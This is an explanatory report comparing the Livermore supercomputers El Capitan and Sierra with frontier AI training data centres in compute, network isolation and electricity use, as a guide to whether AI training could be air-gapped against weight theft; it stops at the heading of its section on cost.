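# El Capitan and Sierra Compared with Frontier AI Training Clusters

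## The machines and why they are compared

El Capitan and Sierra are US government supercomputers installed at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, one of the country's three nuclear weapons laboratories. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the nuclear stockpile, has used both to simulate nuclear weapons on classified networks isolated from the public internet. Sierra was in service from 2018 to October 2025. El Capitan, its successor, is the second-fastest machine on the TOP500, the standard ranking of supercomputers.

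El Capitan and Sierra come up in debates about AI security. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, produces a file of numbers that is very expensive to create and that a thief could copy. Training the model at a site with no outside connection would make the theft much harder. Sceptics reply that modern AI training is too big and too dependent on the outside world for that, and the usual answer is that the weapons laboratories already run some of the largest computers in the world in isolation. Whether AI companies can train frontier models the same way depends on how alike the machines and their work are, and on what "isolation" means at Livermore, where it is somewhat less strict than the word suggests.

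### Weapons without tests

NNSA's task is to ensure the safety, security and reliability of the US nuclear deterrent, according to Science & Technology Review's *Introducing El Capitan* (2024). Until 1992, the weapons laboratories could check a design by exploding a device underground, and computer simulation had a supporting role. McCoy, Clouse and Neely, who have all directed Livermore's weapons computing, describe that role in *Reflections on Notable Events in High Performance Computing at LLNL Since 1995*. When a simulation disagreed with a test, the designers adjusted the code until the two matched. They could then put some trust in the code, provided the next device and its conditions resembled the ones they had tested.

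After testing ended, the laboratories could no longer use that method. They had designed their weapons to be replaced roughly every 25 years, but now had to keep them much longer. As parts aged and materials changed, the laboratories could not set off a new explosion to check whether the old adjustments still applied. The government responded with the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which combines laboratory experiments on materials and components with simulations meant to predict a weapon's behaviour from the physics, with far less tuning to past tests.

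The need for computing comes from that second half. McCoy and colleagues explain that to remove an adjustment, the programmers had to replace it with a better physical model, and better models needed much finer resolution. The simulations also had to be three-dimensional, because the problems of an aging stockpile are three-dimensional and the codes of the 1980s and early 1990s mostly worked in two dimensions. Together these requirements called for simulations thousands to millions of times larger than the state of the art. In 1995 the laboratories set a goal of running a first, coarse 3D simulation of a full weapon system within ten years, and they met it in 2005 on a machine called Purple. 3D work became routine another 15 years later, with Sierra.

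Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that the program has let NNSA extend the lives of Cold War weapons and let the laboratories certify new components and entirely new weapons. The W87-1, a warhead now in design, will be the first modern warhead made wholly of newly manufactured parts. This is the laboratory's assessment of its own work, and nobody can check a full weapon directly without a nuclear test. Still, the government is willing to rely on these simulations for its nuclear deterrent, which explains the size of the computers and the secrecy around them.

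### Measuring a supercomputer

A supercomputer is a large number of servers connected by a fast network. Each server, called a node, has its own processors, memory and network ports. In recent machines, most of the arithmetic happens on accelerators, which are chips built to do many operations at once. Graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known kind. Each El Capitan node has four accelerators called APUs, which combine GPU cores and general-purpose CPU cores in one package.

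The basic unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s, and an exaflop/s is 10^18 FLOP/s.

A figure in FLOP/s is hard to interpret without knowing how many bits each number uses. Computers store numbers in fixed-length formats, and more bits give more digits. The 64-bit format, called FP64 or double precision, keeps about 16 significant decimal digits. BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, keeps two or three. FP8 and FP4 use only 8 and 4 bits, and four bits can represent at most 16 values. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and less memory traffic, so a chip designed for them can process many more per second. Weapons physics relies heavily on double precision, while AI training can use 16 bits and often 8 or fewer.

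The TOP500 ranks machines by High Performance Linpack (HPL), a benchmark that solves a large system of linear equations in double precision. El Capitan scores 1.809 exaflop/s, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), or about 64% of the 2.821 exaflop/s that its chips could theoretically reach without delays in receiving data. It reaches 16.7 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, a variant that does much of the work in lower-precision number formats and then recovers full accuracy mathematically. Comparing El Capitan with an AI cluster using figures from different benchmarks can therefore introduce an error of about a factor of nine.

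The ranking also covers only machines that their owners choose to submit, so El Capitan's second place is among those machines. In the June 2026 top ten, seven systems belong to national laboratories and public research centres and two to the Italian oil company Eni. The only one from a big American cloud company is Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place. The largest AI training clusters are absent, probably because their owners see little point in tying them up to run a double-precision benchmark.

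### From Sierra to El Capitan

IBM built Sierra with its own Power9 processors and Nvidia's V100 GPUs. It entered the TOP500 in third place in 2018 and rose to second the same year, behind its sister Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with an HPL score of 94.64 petaflop/s. It ran classified simulations for about seven years and fell to 23rd in the ranking. In *LC User Meeting*, slides dated 14 October 2025, Gonsiorowski listed the machine as retired and urged Livermore's users to move their data before Sierra's file system closed on 3 November.

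Sierra still worked when Livermore switched it off. SlashGear's *One Of The US' Most Powerful Supercomputers Is No Longer Operating* gives the reasons: IBM and Nvidia had stopped making its chips, IBM no longer supported its version of the operating system, and a machine about 19 times as fast stood next door. Because Sierra had handled weapons data, the staff could not simply sell the parts, so they had the system boards and processors shredded and the flash memory reduced to powder. The laboratory could not easily have reused the machine for open science either. McCoy and colleagues note that security concerns now largely rule out moving a classified system to unclassified use, as Livermore occasionally did in earlier decades.

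El Capitan moved from open to classified work, which is the permitted direction. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it with AMD's MI300A chips, and it entered the TOP500 list in first place in November 2024 with 1.742 exaflop/s (TOP500, *No. 1 since November 2024*). The laboratory held a dedication ceremony in January 2025 (Nextgov, *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows*, 2025). For its first months the machine did unclassified science, including a tsunami-warning project that won the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in supercomputing. On 13 March, England, Tomaschke and Futral (2025), in *El Capitan Systems*, told users that the transfer to the classified facility would start four days later. One of the large file systems would be empty at the start of classified use, and production work would begin in September.

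One reason to run a new computer in the open first is that its faults are easier to fix there. In 1994, Livermore installed a machine from Meiko, a British-owned company, and moved it to the classified side before anyone had found some serious performance faults. Most of the engineers who could fix them were UK citizens and needed escorts on the secure computer floor, which the laboratory said was difficult for everyone. An AI company with an isolated site would risk the same kind of problem each time it installed a new generation of chips.

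El Capitan held first place for about a year and a half. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) still ranked it first, with the new measurement of 1.809 exaflop/s. In June 2026 LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, overtook it with 2.198 exaflop/s, and the November 2026 list left the order unchanged, as reported in Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

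### A frontier AI cluster

This report compares El Capitan and Sierra with machines that companies build for AI. One is the campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its accelerators are Trainium chips, which Amazon designs. Most of the equipment is similar to El Capitan's, with racks of nodes, several accelerators in each node, and a great deal of cable.

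A large AI model is a long series of calculations whose results depend on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the search for good values for these weights. It starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts text or other data from a very large corpus, piece by piece, and the training program adjusts the weights after each batch to make the next predictions slightly better. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

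Inference is running a model to get answers from it, which doesn't change the model's weights. Some inference happens during training, because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate attempts, but most people encounter it when a chatbot answers their question.

A model's weights are the main thing worth stealing, because whoever holds them can run the model. Anthropic sells access to Claude over the internet, so copies of the weights have to sit on servers that process customers' requests. El Capitan has no customers, and the results of a weapons simulation can stay on the classified side permanently. An AI company that copied Livermore's arrangement for training would still need a way to get the finished model out, or would have to serve the public from inside the secure system.

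### What isolation means at Livermore

In the strict sense, an air gap means that a system has no network connection to the public internet or other less trusted networks. Livermore divides its computers into zones by how close they come to this isolation. Users can log in to the Collaboration Zone directly from the internet. To reach the Restricted Zone, they need the laboratory's own network, a virtual private network or an equivalent connection from a sister laboratory, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Access Prerequisites*. El Capitan is in the classified zone, the Secure Computing Facility, while Tuolumne, a smaller machine with the same chips, is in the Collaboration Zone for unclassified work.

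The classified zone's network extends well beyond the building. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's introductory guide, current as of February 2026, people reach the classified machines either from Livermore's internal classified network or, from elsewhere, over SecureNet, the Department of Energy's network for classified traffic. Every session uses Secure Shell, a protocol that encrypts the connection. Remote use is intended. When NNSA upgraded the power and cooling for El Capitan, it said the facility would provide computing to Los Alamos and Sandia, the other two weapons laboratories, as well as to Livermore. Livermore's instructions also show a user on a classified machine in California how to log in to Crossroads, a supercomputer at Los Alamos in New Mexico.

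The weapons sites are becoming more closely linked. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports the launch of the Enterprise Secure Network Hub, a centralised classified computing environment meant to speed up joint design work across the weapons complex, with Livermore as its primary data centre. The precedent is therefore a closed network that connects several sites within one guarded perimeter. This is mildly encouraging for AI companies, because engineers on an isolated network need not all work in one building in Indiana.

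Users need an approved account and a Q clearance, the Department of Energy's clearance for nuclear weapons work. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *New Account Setup*, they receive their first password in person or by US mail. Software and data arrive from the unclassified side over a one-way electronic link, usually within 10 to 15 minutes, or on tapes that the operations staff carry over. Files leave only by tape, after a reviewer trained to recognise classified information approves them.

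Because of that one-way link, El Capitan does not have an air gap in the strict sense. The link carries nothing outward, so an intruder could not use it to steal a file. It could carry something harmful inward, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's file-transfer guide makes each user responsible for guarding against viruses, worms and Trojan horses in whatever they send. A company worried mainly about theft of its model weights could probably accept such a link, but one that feared sabotage of its training run would have to inspect incoming files much more closely.

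## Accelerator counts and computing power

El Capitan debuted with 44,544 accelerators, equivalent to about 44,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs for AI work. Colossus 2, the largest AI site, has the equivalent of nearly 1.5 million. It is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. El Capitan, which NNSA keeps isolated, therefore has about one thirty-third of Colossus 2's computing power for AI. This gap matters less if an AI company needs to isolate only part of its computing, but more if training runs keep growing as fast as the sites have.

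### Counting the chips

Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, is the usual unit for comparing AI computing power. A group of chips amounts to 1,000 H100-equivalents if its combined peak speed in low-precision arithmetic equals that of 1,000 H100s. The table lists chip counts and H100-equivalents for Sierra, El Capitan and the four largest AI sites.

| Machine or site | Date | Compute nodes | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
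|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra | 2018–2025 | 4,320 | 17,280 Nvidia V100 | 2,200 |
| El Capitan, at debut | November 2024 | 11,136 | 44,544 AMD MI300A | 44,000 |
| El Capitan, enlarged | November 2025 | 11,264 | 45,056 AMD MI300A | 45,000 |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | November 2026 | – | about 305,000 Nvidia B300 | 770,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | November 2026 | – | about 1.3 million Amazon Trainium2 | 818,000 |
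| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | November 2026 | – | about 403,000 Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,019,000 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | November 2026 | – | about 580,000 Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,475,000 |

*Sierra*, from the machine's owner, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, lists 4,320 compute nodes with four V100s each. Its total of 4,474 nodes includes machines for logins and other services.

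El Capitan has two node counts because it was expanded. It started with 87 cabinets of 128 nodes each, or 11,136 nodes. By November 2025 it had an 88th cabinet, probably the original test system, which brought the total to 11,264. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Reference Systems* lists 11,520 nodes, but the figures for processor cores, memory and APUs on the same page all correspond to 11,136 nodes.

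The extra cabinet explains part of the rise in El Capitan's HPL score. The first run used 11,039,616 cores, according to ADMIN Magazine's *El Capitan Retains Lead on TOP500 Supercomputer List*, and the later one used 11,340,000, according to TOP500. Each MI300A counts as 252 cores on the list (24 CPU cores and 228 GPU compute units), so the first run used 43,808 APUs and the second 45,000. The number of chips rose by 2.7% and the score by 3.8%, so most of the gain came from running the benchmark on more of the machine. The rest presumably came from tuning.

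The figures for AI sites are less certain. Most come from *Data Centers*, a public database that the research group Epoch AI compiles from satellite images, building permits and company statements. Where a company discloses its chips, the estimate is fairly direct. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* draws on SpaceX's IPO filing, which describes 110,000 GB200 processors followed by 330,000 of the newer GB300. Epoch AI converts those 440,000 chips to 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 each. Applying the same ratio to the November figure gives the 580,000 chips in the table.

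Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* gives 302,400 B300s at Abilene, and the rest of the site's capacity corresponds to about 100,000 B200s. The count for New Carlisle is rougher. In October 2025, when the site had 300,000 H100-equivalents, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running there, and the count is scaled up from that figure.

Confusion over Nvidia's product names can also double a GPU count. Strictly, a GB200 is a package with two B200 GPUs, so 110,000 GB200s would contain 220,000 GPUs. But Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that people in the industry usually use "GB200" to mean a single GPU, and its estimates use the term the same way.

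For other sites, the researchers infer the number of chips from visible cooling equipment and the electricity use it implies. These estimates can change a lot. Epoch AI's June data put Meta's Prometheus site at 760,000 H100-equivalents, *Meta Prometheus* put it at 536,000 in early October 2026, and the group's late-November ranking puts it at 770,000. Some sites in the table could easily be in the wrong order, but such errors are far too small to close the gap between any of them and El Capitan.

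### From chips to H100-equivalents

Manufacturers publish a peak speed for each chip in each number format. With 16-bit numbers, the peak is about 980 teraflop/s (trillion FLOP/s) for the MI300A, 125 for the V100 and 989 for the H100. To convert a machine, multiply its number of chips by the peak speed of one, then divide by the peak speed of an H100:

El Capitan: 44,544 × 980 ÷ 989 ≈ 44,100 H100-equivalents

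Sierra: 17,280 × 125 ÷ 989 ≈ 2,200 H100-equivalents

An MI300A is almost exactly as fast as an H100 on this measure, while it takes about eight V100s to equal one.

Epoch AI uses 8-bit speeds instead, because it believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, reaching 1,979 teraflop/s. The MI300A's speed also doubles, so El Capitan's total in H100 equivalents stays the same and the comparison with AI sites is fair. Sierra's V100s have no 8-bit floating-point mode, so Sierra is equivalent to only about 1,100 H100s working at 8 bits.

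Nvidia often advertises a peak speed that its chips can reach only when a fixed share of the numbers are zeros they can skip. For the H100 at 8 bits, that speed is 3,958 teraflop/s, twice the peak without skipping. Ordinary training doesn't have that pattern of zeros, so Epoch AI halves the advertised figure. If two machines' figures both assume skipped zeros, halving only one makes the comparison wrong by a factor of two.

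An H100-equivalent measures only peak arithmetic speed. Two sites with the same total can have very different memory and networks, and so train at different speeds. The unit is good enough for comparing machines that differ by a factor of 30, but I would not use it to choose between two that differ by 20%.

Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists 18 operating buildings, which average about 45,000 H100-equivalents each. El Capitan has roughly the same AI computing power as one of these buildings. A single building at Abilene, where the chips are newer, has almost three times as much as El Capitan.

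### When El Capitan would have matched the largest AI site

In September 2024, two months before El Capitan entered the TOP500, SpaceXAI's first Memphis site, Colossus 1, became the largest AI data centre when it reached 100,000 H100-equivalents. El Capitan had less than half as much computing power. New Carlisle took the record in June 2025 with 300,000 H100-equivalents. It was still the largest in September 2025, when El Capitan's classified production work was due to begin, and had about seven times El Capitan's computing power. The record was 760,000 in May 2026 and is now 1,475,000.

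Epoch AI fitted a trend to ten observations of the record up to May 2026 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, or a doubling about every seven months. To test the effect of data errors, the researchers randomly varied each site's size and opening date 1,000 times. Most of the resulting trends had the record doubling every five to ten months. Colossus 2's growth since May 2026 fits the central estimate well. The record rose almost fifteenfold from September 2024 to November 2026, which is also a doubling about every seven months.

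The series begins in August 2024 with a site already larger than El Capitan, so the date when they would have been equal has to be estimated by extending the trend backwards. The fitted line falls from 93,000 in August 2024 to El Capitan's 44,000 at the end of December 2023. With the slower and faster growth rates from the simulations, the date moves to September 2023 or February 2024. El Capitan would have matched the largest AI site around the start of 2024, close to a year before it appeared on the TOP500.

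At that time, El Capitan would have been a very large machine by any AI company's standards. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents across all its sites at the end of 2023. El Capitan would have equalled more than 40% of that total. Two years later, OpenAI had about 1.7 million, and El Capitan would have equalled 2.5% of that.

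NNSA's machines have improved quickly, though at a different pace from the AI sites. El Capitan has about 20 times Sierra's 16-bit speed and entered the rankings a little over six years after it, equivalent to doubling about every 18 months. Another twentyfold increase on the same schedule would give NNSA about 890,000 H100-equivalents in 2031, slightly more than New Carlisle has today. Growth at the AI sites may also slow. In June, Epoch AI expected no data centre to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expected growth to return to the trend, with Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana reaching 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028.

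### How long a training run would take

The total number of floating-point operations in a training run, in FLOP, allows a rough estimate of how long a given machine would need. No machine works at its peak speed throughout, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. A reasonable assumption for a large training run is 35% of the 16-bit peak. The time is then:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × 0.35)

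El Capitan's 44,544 chips have a combined peak of about 4.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At 35% of that peak, the machine would run at 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Outside estimates put the training compute for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. El Capitan would take 1.3 million seconds, or 15 days, to perform that much computation at the 35% rate. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by similar estimates, and El Capitan would need just over a year for it.

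| Size of run | Sierra | El Capitan | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP (about GPT-3, 2020) | 5 days | 6 hours | 10 minutes |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP (about GPT-4, 2023) | 10 months | 15 days | 11 hours |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (about Grok 4, 2025) | 21 years | 1 year | 11 days |
| 4.4 × 10^27 FLOP (100 days of Colossus 2) | 185 years | 9 years | 100 days |

These times assume that one run uses the entire machine. On Sierra, that would have required special permission, because the laboratory limited ordinary jobs to 2,048 nodes and 24 hours. Under those limits, a run the size of GPT-4 would have needed nearly 650 one-day jobs, each picking up where the last one stopped. Using 8-bit numbers could cut the times for El Capitan and Colossus 2 by up to half, but it would not speed up Sierra.

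The size of a frontier run in 2026 is harder to establish because the leading companies rarely disclose it. The last row of the table gives a rough ceiling by assuming that one run used all of Colossus 2, at its current size, for 100 days at 16 bits. El Capitan would need about nine years to do the same work, which is longer than Sierra's working life. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents if past trends continued. That equals about 57 El Capitans and is more computing power than any single site now has.

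El Capitan is still a capable machine for AI. In three months, at the same 35% utilization, it could do about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, six times as much as GPT-4 took. NNSA could in principle use it to train a model entirely inside a classified facility that would have been at the frontier a few years ago. But NNSA could not keep up with the AI companies that way, even if the weapons programme gave up the machine.

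### How much of a site one training run uses

Comparing El Capitan with a whole AI site probably overstates the computing power available to a single training run. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* cautions that a site may run many jobs in parallel or serve several users. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2, for example. The database also counts nearby buildings, usually within 10 kilometres of each other, as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, even if no network connects them.

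Epoch AI estimates that a company with 1 million H100-equivalents could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4 at once. This is consistent with the example above. One million H100-equivalents is about 23 El Capitans, each of which could finish such a run in 15 days, so a company willing to let each run take a month or two could have dozens going at the same time.

Any company also uses much of its computing for things other than training. In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and development and inference for customers. Final training runs accounted for less than half of its research and development computing in 2024, and experiments used the rest. If that pattern held in 2025, final runs used under a quarter of the total on average. A quarter of OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 is around 435,000, or ten times El Capitan's computing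 power.

Ten is much more manageable than 33 or 57. But that figure is based on an average, and a company's biggest run could take a much larger share of its computing power for a few months. It is also not obvious that a company could isolate only its final run. Its experiments produce their own weights, sometimes of models nearly as capable as the final one, and the methods a rival would most like to have. If it did isolate only the final run, it would have to decide which of these weights and methods it was willing to lose.

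A site's accelerator count can also understate the size of a training run, because a run can span several sites. Epoch AI notes that companies can join several campuses into one cluster, though this is still uncommon and has so far been demonstrated only below frontier scale. El Capitan is a less useful guide to such clusters. NNSA's classified network lets people at other laboratories use the machine, but that is much less demanding than making accelerators hundreds of kilometres apart work on the same calculation.

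### Why the TOP500 misses the largest machines

Most AI companies keep their machines off the TOP500, so El Capitan's second place on the list doesn't show that it is close in size to their largest machines. The ranking was a better guide to relative size when the largest computers mostly belonged to governments and research centres that wanted a place on it. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) lists Microsoft's Eagle, but the top ten doesn't include the company's Fairwater site in Atlanta, which has about 769,000 H100-equivalents.

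Like AI companies, China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois withhold their results, even when they run the benchmark to test a new machine (The Next Platform, 2025). Machine time is one reason for an AI company not to submit. Another is that many recent AI chips are slow at double-precision arithmetic, so a good cluster could score poorly.

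The TOP500 list is changing very slowly during an enormous construction boom. It had 45 new systems in November 2025 and 27 a year later, or 5.4% of the list, according to Xinhua. TOP500 (2026) called 27 the lowest number ever by a wide margin. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, linked the drop to AI data centres taking up the new hardware. That is plausible, but low turnover alone doesn't prove it, because government laboratories buy large machines several years apart and a quiet year can happen by chance. However, the speed needed to reach the lower ranks continued to rise.

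Even the order of machines on the list depends on the type of work. LineShine, the Chinese system that overtook El Capitan in June, came fourth on a benchmark closer to AI computing. Experts cited in a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune (2026) said LineShine's first place did not make it the world's fastest computer for AI.

Epoch's database is a better guide to AI sites than the TOP500, but it is also incomplete. Epoch estimates that it covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Epoch looks for the largest sites first, so most of the sites it misses are probably small. A government could keep a large AI site off both lists, but the cooling equipment and electrical substations would be difficult to hide from satellites.

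## Electricity and cost

El Capitan draws about 30 megawatts (MW) while running the TOP500 benchmark. New Carlisle, Amazon's campus in Indiana, has about 1,037 MW for its computing hardware, or 35 times as much, and cost about 65 times as much to build. Livermore upgraded the power and cooling of its computing centre to accommodate El Capitan. A gigawatt site needs its own substations and sometimes its own power plant. It can also disturb the surrounding grid, and each idle day costs its owner more than $20 million.

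### Four measures of power

Published power figures for supercomputers and AI sites often measure different things. The TOP500 (2026) lists the power a machine draws while running the HPL benchmark, which is 29.7 MW for El Capitan. Peak draw is the most a machine can use, and the building must be able to supply it. El Capitan's peak is 34.8 MW. SlashGear reports that Sierra drew about 7.4 MW on HPL and could draw about 11 MW.

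For AI sites, Epoch AI estimates IT power, which is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware. Total facility power also includes cooling, lighting and losses in the power equipment. Epoch AI calculates it by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. This ratio is the peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE. Ordinary PUE is an average over a longer period and tends to be lower, because cooling equipment uses the most power on hot days. Google's ordinary PUE averaged 1.09 in 2025.

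| Machine or site | Draw on HPL | Peak draw (supercomputers) or IT power (AI sites) | Total facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra | 7.4 MW | 11 MW | – |
| El Capitan | 29.7 MW | 34.8 MW | – |
| Stargate Abilene | – | 824 MW | about 1,150 MW |
| Colossus 2 | – | 946 MW | about 1,320 MW |
| New Carlisle | – | 1,037 MW | about 1,240 MW |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin (planned, 2028) | – | 2,263 MW | 2,700–3,200 MW |

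An AI site needs much more power than the number of chips multiplied by one chip's power rating. Epoch AI estimates that for each watt Nvidia's GB200 chips use, the servers need 1.53 watts in total, all the IT equipment needs 1.74 and the whole facility needs 2.44, so the chips account for about 41% of the facility's power.

The ratio of 35 to 1 compares New Carlisle's capacity with El Capitan's power draw on a benchmark. Using El Capitan's peak draw instead is fairer and gives 30 to 1. According to Epoch AI, AI sites use 60–80% of their capacity on average, which would be 620 to 830 MW at New Carlisle.

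Epoch AI expects about 80% of its IT power estimates for AI sites to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that gives a range of about 740 to 1,450 MW, or 25 to 49 times El Capitan's draw on HPL. Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2's power at 1,246 MW in July 2026 and at 946 MW in early November. The lower figure is for 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. At the same efficiency, the site's late-November total of 1,475,000 would need about 1,250 MW, which would put Colossus 2 ahead of New Carlisle in power as well.

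El Capitan is about as efficient as the AI sites. Its peak draw is about 770 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 810 at Abilene, 850 at Colossus 2 and 1,270 at New Carlisle. The AI companies use much more electricity because they have many more chips. Isolating a site would not change that, but isolating only part of a company's computing would involve fewer chips and so less electricity. At Abilene's efficiency, the 435,000 H100-equivalents estimated earlier as an average ceiling for OpenAI's final training runs would need about 350 MW, ten times El Capitan's peak.

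The nine supercomputers in the June 2026 top ten with listed power figures together draw 205 MW, a fifth of New Carlisle's IT power. The gap is widening. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. NNSA's peak draw roughly tripled between Sierra and El Capitan, equivalent to doubling about every four years.

### What a gigawatt site needs

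Livermore prepared for El Capitan with the Exascale Computing Facility Modernization project, which it finished in 2022 for less than the $100 million budget. *The Road to El Capitan*, by Auten and Epperly, describes the result as an 85 MW power and cooling system. That was enough for El Capitan and Sierra at the same time, since their combined peak was about 46 MW.

At a gigawatt, the electrical equipment is a large part of the site. Satellite images of Abilene show substations and natural gas turbines beside the data centre buildings. A company that generates its own power can open a site before its grid connection is ready, but Epoch AI expects almost every site to connect to the grid eventually. Operators have often installed enough backup diesel generators to carry the full load, but the largest AI sites increasingly have far fewer. If the grid failed, such a site would probably have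 to stop much of its computing.

Electricity is also hard to get in these quantities. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at Meta, describes it as a tighter constraint than the supply of AI chips and notes that total US generating capacity grew by only 41 gigawatts in 2024. New Carlisle, including its cooling equipment, could use about 3% of that increase.

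Data centres are now large enough to worry grid operators. On 22 July 2026, 3.8 gigawatts of load, mostly data centres, suddenly disconnected in Northern Virginia. It was the largest such event in the history of PJM, the regional grid operator, according to *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026). A sudden loss of demand is dangerous because electricity supply and demand must stay balanced from moment to moment. PJM responded by considering "ride-through" standards, which would require data centres to stay connected during brief disturbances.

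Earlier that month, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had already ordered mandatory reliability standards for data centres (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes such standards, and PJM submitted separate proposals to the commission in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). An isolated AI site on the grid would have to follow the same rules as any other site, and its operator would have to deal regularly with outside engineers about its equipment.

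### When thousands of chips pause together

Training can make a site's power use rise and fall quickly. The accelerators in a training job calculate at the same time, then pause to exchange results before any can continue. During the pause, an H100's power use falls by about 80% within milliseconds. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for smoothing these changes, gives the example of a 50,000-GPU job that uses 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating.

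Meta ran into this problem while training its Llama 3 models. Its paper on them describes instant fluctuations on the order of tens of megawatts, which SemiAnalysis notes came from a cluster of 24,000 H100s with 30 MW of IT capacity. That cluster was about the size of El Capitan. The fluctuations can't have been much more than half its capacity, judging by the power ratings of the chips. An H100 uses up to 700 watts when computing and about 100 when idle, and about a tenth of the incoming power is lost in the power supplies. The swing that the grid has to absorb is therefore:

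(700 − 100) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 667 watts per GPU

A power swing of about 667 W per GPU comes to 16 MW for 24,000 GPUs. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) applies the same per-GPU figure to 100,000 H100s and gets 66.7 MW. If one job used all of Abilene's roughly 403,000 GPUs with no smoothing, the swing at that rate would be about 270 MW. The actual swing would probably be larger, because the newer chips there use more power than an H100.

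The timing of the swings matters as well as their size. Power lines and generators have natural frequencies, and a load that pulses at one of them can build up an oscillation. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) presents production data from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. In a large training job, most of the variation in power was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Long transmission lines can resonate below 1 cycle per second, and neighbouring generators between about 1 and 2.5. The shafts of large turbines are vulnerable from about 7 cycles per second upwards.

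In 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida set off oscillations that continued until its operators took it out of service. The oscillations were about 200 MW at their source and did no serious damage. The swing calculated for Abilene is of similar size, although only part of it would repeat at a single frequency. The Department of Energy warns that oscillations from AI training could interfere with equipment at nearby power plants. Shannon Miller, whose company Mainspring Energy works on private power grids for data centres, told Fortune (2026) that half the load of a gigawatt site can flicker on and off every few seconds. Mainspring has a commercial interest in the problem, but a swing of half a gigawatt is plausible for a site that runs one job on all its chips.

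The weapons laboratories have had the same problem with power swings on a smaller scale. Sequoia, an earlier Livermore machine, drew up to 9.6 MW, with swings of more than 4 MW, according to OSIsoft, a company that made monitoring software. Slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory attribute swings of 5 MW to scheduled maintenance. The utility that served Los Alamos wanted hourly demand forecasts at least a day ahead, accurate to within 1 MW, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2013). For machines of El Capitan's generation, Koenig, Klingert and colleagues expected swings of up to 20 MW in 15 milliseconds. The laboratories have relevant experience, but a gigawatt site could produce swings more than ten times as large.

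Operators can reduce the swings in power draw without an outside connection. At Meta's 150 MW cluster of 83,000 GB200 chips, Ardestani and colleagues ran meaningless calculations on the chips whenever they would otherwise have paused. This removed the pulses from training and slowed the real work by less than 3%, but it used up to 800 watts per chip. Batteries or other storage in the racks waste less energy. *EasyRider* describes a new power supply for each rack that spreads a sudden drop in power draw over tens of seconds.

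Even a site with smooth demand has to share some information with its utility. Choukse and colleagues explain that utilities limit how fast a large user can change its load, and that they compare its planned and actual use every 5 to 15 minutes. If the user strays too far from its plan, the utility may impose a financial penalty or order it to cut back. The operator of an isolated site would have to send the utility forecasts of its power use, which would reveal something about when it was training.

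### What the machines cost

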